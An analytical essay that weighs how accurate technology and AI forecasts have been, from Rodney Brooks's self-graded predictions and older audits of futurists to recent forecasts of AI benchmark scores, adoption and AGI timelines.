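Brooks was too hard on himself about the conversational agent. His prediction described one that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns. In 2024 he accepted that ChatGPT met the second condition but said it had no lasting memory. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, which is long-term context in the ordinary sense. In January 2026 he still wrote that he had been too optimistic, but he described a more demanding goal that wasn't in his prediction, an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

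Brooks's marking favours his opinion that AI is less capable than it looks, which helped his score on the taxi forecast but hurt it on the one about conversation. He has asked himself in public whether he can be unbiased after 45 years in the field, and answered, "Probably not." He also has a commercial reason to care about remote assistance, because his current company, Robust.AI, sells warehouse robots that work without it.

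Authors who score their own predictions also decide which statements count as predictions. In January 2021 Brooks wrote that the "random rants" of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would "not let it be part of any serious product". Less than six months later GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. Brooks scores only the predictions in his tables, and this remark was in the text, so it doesn't affect his record.

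### What a "no earlier than" date is worth

A "no earlier than" forecast can come true even if the event never happens. Suppose one person says that robots will cook in most restaurants no earlier than 2035, and another says that they will start to do so between 2035 and 2040. Both are right if it happens in 2037, but only the first is right if it never happens. The second forecast is wrong if the change comes before 2035 or after 2040, and it is far more useful to someone planning a restaurant. If progress were slow, a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" next to everything would have a perfect record for decades.

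Brooks's tables contain 36 "no earlier than" dates, six entries of "not in my lifetime", and only ten "by" dates. Twenty-three of the 36 "no earlier than" dates fall before 2030, and by his own scoring 22 of those held. The exception, which he says he wrote in frustration, was a forecast that investors would not see the limits of deep learning before 2021.

A rate of 22 out of 23 sounds excellent, but it needs a baseline. Brooks gave no probabilities, so suppose that "no earlier than" means he was 90% sure. His Brier score is then

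(22 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 23 ≈ 0.045

A forecaster who was certain that none of the 23 things would happen before its date would score 1/23, or about 0.043. The two scores are practically equal because, until its date arrives, a "no earlier than" forecast is the same as the baseline forecast of no change and can hardly ever beat it.

In 2018, "no change" was an unpopular prediction about driverless cars. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and by his count none had come true. A reader would have done much better trusting Brooks than the executives.

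The best way to score a string of one-sided forecasts is therefore to give credit where a reasonable forecaster expected the event sooner. Brooks took a real risk, for example, when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In late 2022 their sales were growing by 68% a year, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) he calculated that this rate would bring their share to 28% in 2025. The actual share that year was under 8.5%.

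Credit for a correct forecast should also depend on why it came true. Brooks predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would not open before 2021, and that garages where cars park themselves would not open before 2023. Both forecasts held because almost nobody tried to build these things, not because building them was hard. He asked whether he deserved credit for that, and he deserves little.

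A "no earlier than" date allows for any later date, so it can't be too optimistic. When Brooks calls such dates too optimistic, he is treating them as rough estimates of when the event would happen. His five two-sided windows test those estimates better, and three of them can already be graded. He was right that an American company would launch astronauts into orbit between 2019 and 2021, wrong that weekly tourist flights to the edge of space would begin by 2026, and partly right about the "next big thing". The other two windows, for city centres that ban human drivers and for dexterous robot hands, close in 2031 and 2040. Three results are too few to judge him by, but they give a more realistic picture of his foresight than 22 out of 23.

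Other authors who grade their own predictions have the opposite problem. The State of AI Report mostly forecasts that something will happen within a year, and each forecast counts as a miss if it doesn't. Its authors have marked a third of their forecasts as misses, but that doesn't make them worse forecasters than Brooks.

The writer Daniel Miessler had an AI grade his predictions in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*. In December 2016 he predicted that every object, including cars, buildings and whole cities, would have a standard interface through which people could question and control it. The AI judged that this was "genuinely happening" for services, and cited a protocol that connects AI models to other software. That judgment is generous, since the prediction was mainly about physical objects. The prediction also had no deadline, so no one could ever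 mark it wrong.

Brooks's newest predictions are harder to score than his old ones. In March 2025 he made five predictions, which he calls "directional", for the period up to 2036. One says the dexterity of humanoid robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He doesn't define "pathetic", and he expects dexterity to improve markedly, so the verdict in 2036 will depend more on his judgement than the verdicts of the past eight years did.

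### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, explained why he thinks so many forecasts come too early. He separates four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research:** a new idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Neural networks took far longer, from a first model of neurons in 1943 to deep learning's breakthrough in 2012.
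- **Hype:** public excitement can grow within months. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco advertised AI agents, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on the buses was about them.
- **Deployment at scale:** software typically needs twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass use, and hardware needs longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987.
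- **Economic change:** technologies such as electricity and container shipping took more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

He argues that people go wrong when they see one process moving fast and assume the others will keep up. This explanation fits several failed forecasts well, including Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis.

Chatbots are a serious counterexample to his figure for software. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release. Brooks measures deployment from a finished product, so the count starts at that release rather than at the transformer in 2017 or the neural networks of the 1940s. The measured time also depends on the end point. He illustrates slow adoption with Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012, although many web servers already ran on it around 2000.

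When a reader asked under the post whether generative AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that there was no reason to assume it. ChatGPT's growth is a reason to assume it, at least for products that people can use alone. Brooks notes that software costs nothing to copy if the machines already exist, and in 2022 billions of people had a phone or computer that could open a chatbot. By contrast, engineers meant IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses and another of his examples, to replace the old system by about 2003, but in 2024 the old system still carried more than half of internet traffic. Network operators had to change their equipment to adopt IPv6, and gained little from doing so before others did.

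His twenty-year estimate may still be about right for businesses, which have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new tool. Only about a quarter of American companies use AI at all. The test of his estimate is how many have reorganised their work around AI by the early 2040s.

It is too early to test the fifty years he allows for economic change. Furman's estimate of a 0.6% gain in American GDP is consistent with a transformation that takes fifty years or one that takes fifteen, because either could still look small four years after ChatGPT.

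## What other audits of forecasts found

Audits of older and larger collections of predictions, going back to 1890, make it possible to judge whether forecasters did worse in the late 2010s than they usually do. Brooks's tables and the AI forecasts of that period are too narrow for this, since the tables cover 43 developments and most of the forecasts concern one family of technologies in one decade.

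### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002). Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and Albright counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the four worst.

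About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50% in any other field. The economist John Kay described the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. He added that some of the missing inventions, such as automated department stores, were feasible but unwanted.

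Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They gave no probability for each item, but they had a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have put each of the original hundred above that. Anyone who gives 83% to a hundred events, of which 45 happen, has a Brier score of

0.45 × (1 − 0.83)² + 0.55 × 0.83² ≈ 0.39

Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations that were "very likely" by a given year is a list of predictions, although they wrote that they weren't trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". PwC later described its $15.7 trillion figure in a similar way, as the size of a prize.

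### Why one audit found 14% and another 76%

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that between 38% and 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. A forecast succeeded if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 2010 for 2020 would be right if the event came between 2017 and 2023. The study grew out of a project for the US Defense Department whose researchers eventually extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

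Kott and Perconti (2018), two managers at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a very different result for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* covers 81 statements about the technology of land warfare in 2020, taken from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A technology counted as available if someone in any developed country had a fully tested system, offered it for sale or used it, even as an experiment.

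Most of the gap could come from the scoring rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a device would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's experts would give the forecast full marks. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, the forecast would fail, because the margin is seven and a half years and the device appeared before the middle of 2012.

Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways too. Their experts finished judging the forecasts by 2018, two years before the deadline, and could give partial credit. But Kott and Perconti also rewrote "X may be available if the research succeeds" as "X will be available", which made the forecasters look more certain than they were. Both were managers who wanted to know whether such forecasts could help direct research budgets like their own, so they had some reason to hope for a good result.

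The marking rule matters even more for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers. Admirers say that 86% of the predictions on a Wikipedia list came true. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list in *Futurist predictions* and got 7%.

None of these auditors could count the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation of their study than the forecasts' vague wording. An auditor who starts from a list of predicted inventions will find many that came late or never, but can't find the ones the list left out. The results therefore overstate how often forecasters were too optimistic.

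### Horizon, numbers and expertise

The auditors mostly agree that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues tested nine characteristics of forecasts, and only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect. Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 show the same decline. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, his predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The main exception is the high score for military forecasts, which came from a scoring rule that ignored whether developments arrived earlier than predicted.

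The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run the best-known forecasting tournaments, wrote that experts' accuracy on politics and economics "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser points out in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the measured decline was smaller than Tetlock's wording suggests. In a later tournament, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year ahead, while superforecasters still did much better. But most questions in that tournament covered one to six months, so its results provide little evidence about forecasts for the 2040s.

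Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, but that experts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which reviewed several cases, also rated models above expert judgement.

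Still, nobody assigned the methods at random. Forecasters use trend data where good data exist, such as for the speed of computer chips, and such quantities may be easier to predict by any method. Muehlhauser makes this objection to nearly all studies of forecasting. Trend data also help only if the forecaster measures the trend accurately. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and would rise by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu put the American rate at about 0.2 years annually.

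The evidence conflicts on whether specialists forecast better than generalists. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes and found that expertise in the specific subject made no difference. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) mistakenly reported that, in a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, experts' dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

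Luu thinks that deep knowledge of a subject helps forecasters. None of the futurists Luu could score got more than 10% right, and they tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every topic. Steve Yegge, a programmer who made predictions about the software industry, got about 50% right. In the 1990s, Microsoft's executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software and might matter more than Windows. But Luu took the futurists from a list in Wikipedia and picked the better forecasters from memory because they had done well, so the comparison was bound to favour the specialists.

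There is better evidence that social effects are harder to predict than inventions. Wise found predictions of technology's effects significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, nearly all of them for at least thirty years ahead. Subtracting the purely technological predictions from each writer's total leaves those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture:

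| Writer | Correct about technology alone | Correct about its interaction with society |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

These figures leave out ambiguous cases. All three writers did worse on society than on technology. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" and uses it to argue that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, though readers may disagree about whether half right is fine.

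The late-2010s forecasters were fairly typical by these standards. Like the others, they did better on information than on physical machines and had the most trouble with the effects on society.

### After 2020, most forecasters expected too little

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for paid forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests. The best score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to what the forecasters expected for 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. But Steinhardt noted in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they had overestimated progress in making image-recognition programs resist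 deliberately altered pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress when it scored its 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across that question and three others about AI test scores, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. The experts' advantage was specific to AI; over all subjects, the two groups did about equally well. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to become cheaper than it did.

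The forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed were much closer. The median forecaster was about right on both FrontierMath and RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine-learning research. The larger misses were again underestimates. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the hacking test Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more bullish than most,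 but he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. They know about models that the public hasn't seen, but they have the same incentive to raise expectations as the carmakers, whose predictions were off by years. The company leaders were far more accurate than the carmakers, though 18 months ahead is much easier to forecast than five years.

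### Do the two records conflict?

Forecasters in the late 2010s were far too early in predicting a million robotaxis and machines doing half of all tasks. Since 2020, the usual mistake has been to expect too little. One explanation is that the recent audits mostly cover forecasts of what models can do and what customers pay for them, whereas the worst of the older forecasts were about vehicles, jobs and economic growth.

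If this explanation is right, forecasters in the 2010s should already have been too cautious about software, and those in the 2020s should still be too bold about other things. Some evidence supports both predictions. Levermore scored the 2016 survey and found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code but more slowly in robotics. The tournament participants who underestimated AI in 2022 were also too optimistic about hydrogen.

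Revenue fits this pattern less well because it measures adoption rather than capability. Adoption has also been faster than forecasters expected, at least among paying customers. But a company can spend heavily on AI before its output rises, so high AI revenue is compatible with the small effects on profits and output that economists have measured so far.

The other explanation is that progress sped up, but a steady acceleration fits only part of the record. It would explain why the researchers surveyed in 2016 were nearly right about the overall pace for six years and then badly wrong about mathematics. But Steinhardt's forecasters missed badly as early as 2022, and those in Epoch AI's survey were close in 2025.

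Changes in forecasters' dates also suggest that progress came in bursts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks when various people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again. Even a good forecaster may change direction like this, since no one can know in advance what the next news will be.

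To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have the same people forecast capabilities, adoption and social effects on the same day, and do this every year. Suppose that in 2024 a panel predicted test scores for 2028 and also predicted that AI would add 1% to American output by then. If the scores turn out far higher than predicted but AI adds only 0.5%, the subject of the forecast matters most. If AI adds 3%, faster progress has reached the economy, and forecasters have gone from expecting too much to expecting too little there too. Few such forecasts made since 2020 can be checked yet. For now, the difference in subject explains more of the conflict, because it accounts for errors in both directions at the same time. Faster progress is still the more natural explanation for the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which surprised even people who had been optimistic a year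 earlier.

### Forecasts that are still open

One forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey comes due within weeks. It concerns the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

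Those answers imply that the length doubles about every seven or eight months. If that continued, AI would reach eight-hour tasks by around the end of 2027, but the median dates forecast for eight hours were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts and the public must therefore expect a sharp slowdown almost immediately after the period they forecast in detail. They could be right, since Kay's examples show that long-running trends can stop suddenly, but a forecast so far from the trend needs a specific reason.

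The panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation also make its forecast look earlier than it was, because they assume that such AI arrives this century. The median superforecaster gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of it arriving by 2047 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

Both dates are 21 to 24 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012 that the most common prediction for AI was 15 to 25 years ahead, so these dates may partly reflect habit. The recent audits suggest that these forecasters will again prove too cautious, but those audits covered a few years at most, and a date for "every" occupation depends on whichever one takes AI longest. AI could outperform most lawyers, accountants and programmers long before then.

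Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reported a much bolder forecast: 91% of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly about how fast it will improve. The public was among the groups that made the largest errors in Todd's audit, which favours the staff's view. But the staff work for a company that gains if people share their expectations, and 91% is the share of respondents who expected this, not the probability that it will happen. It may also be hard to agree in 2030 on whether the forecast was right, because Nobel committees often wait decades before recognising a discovery.
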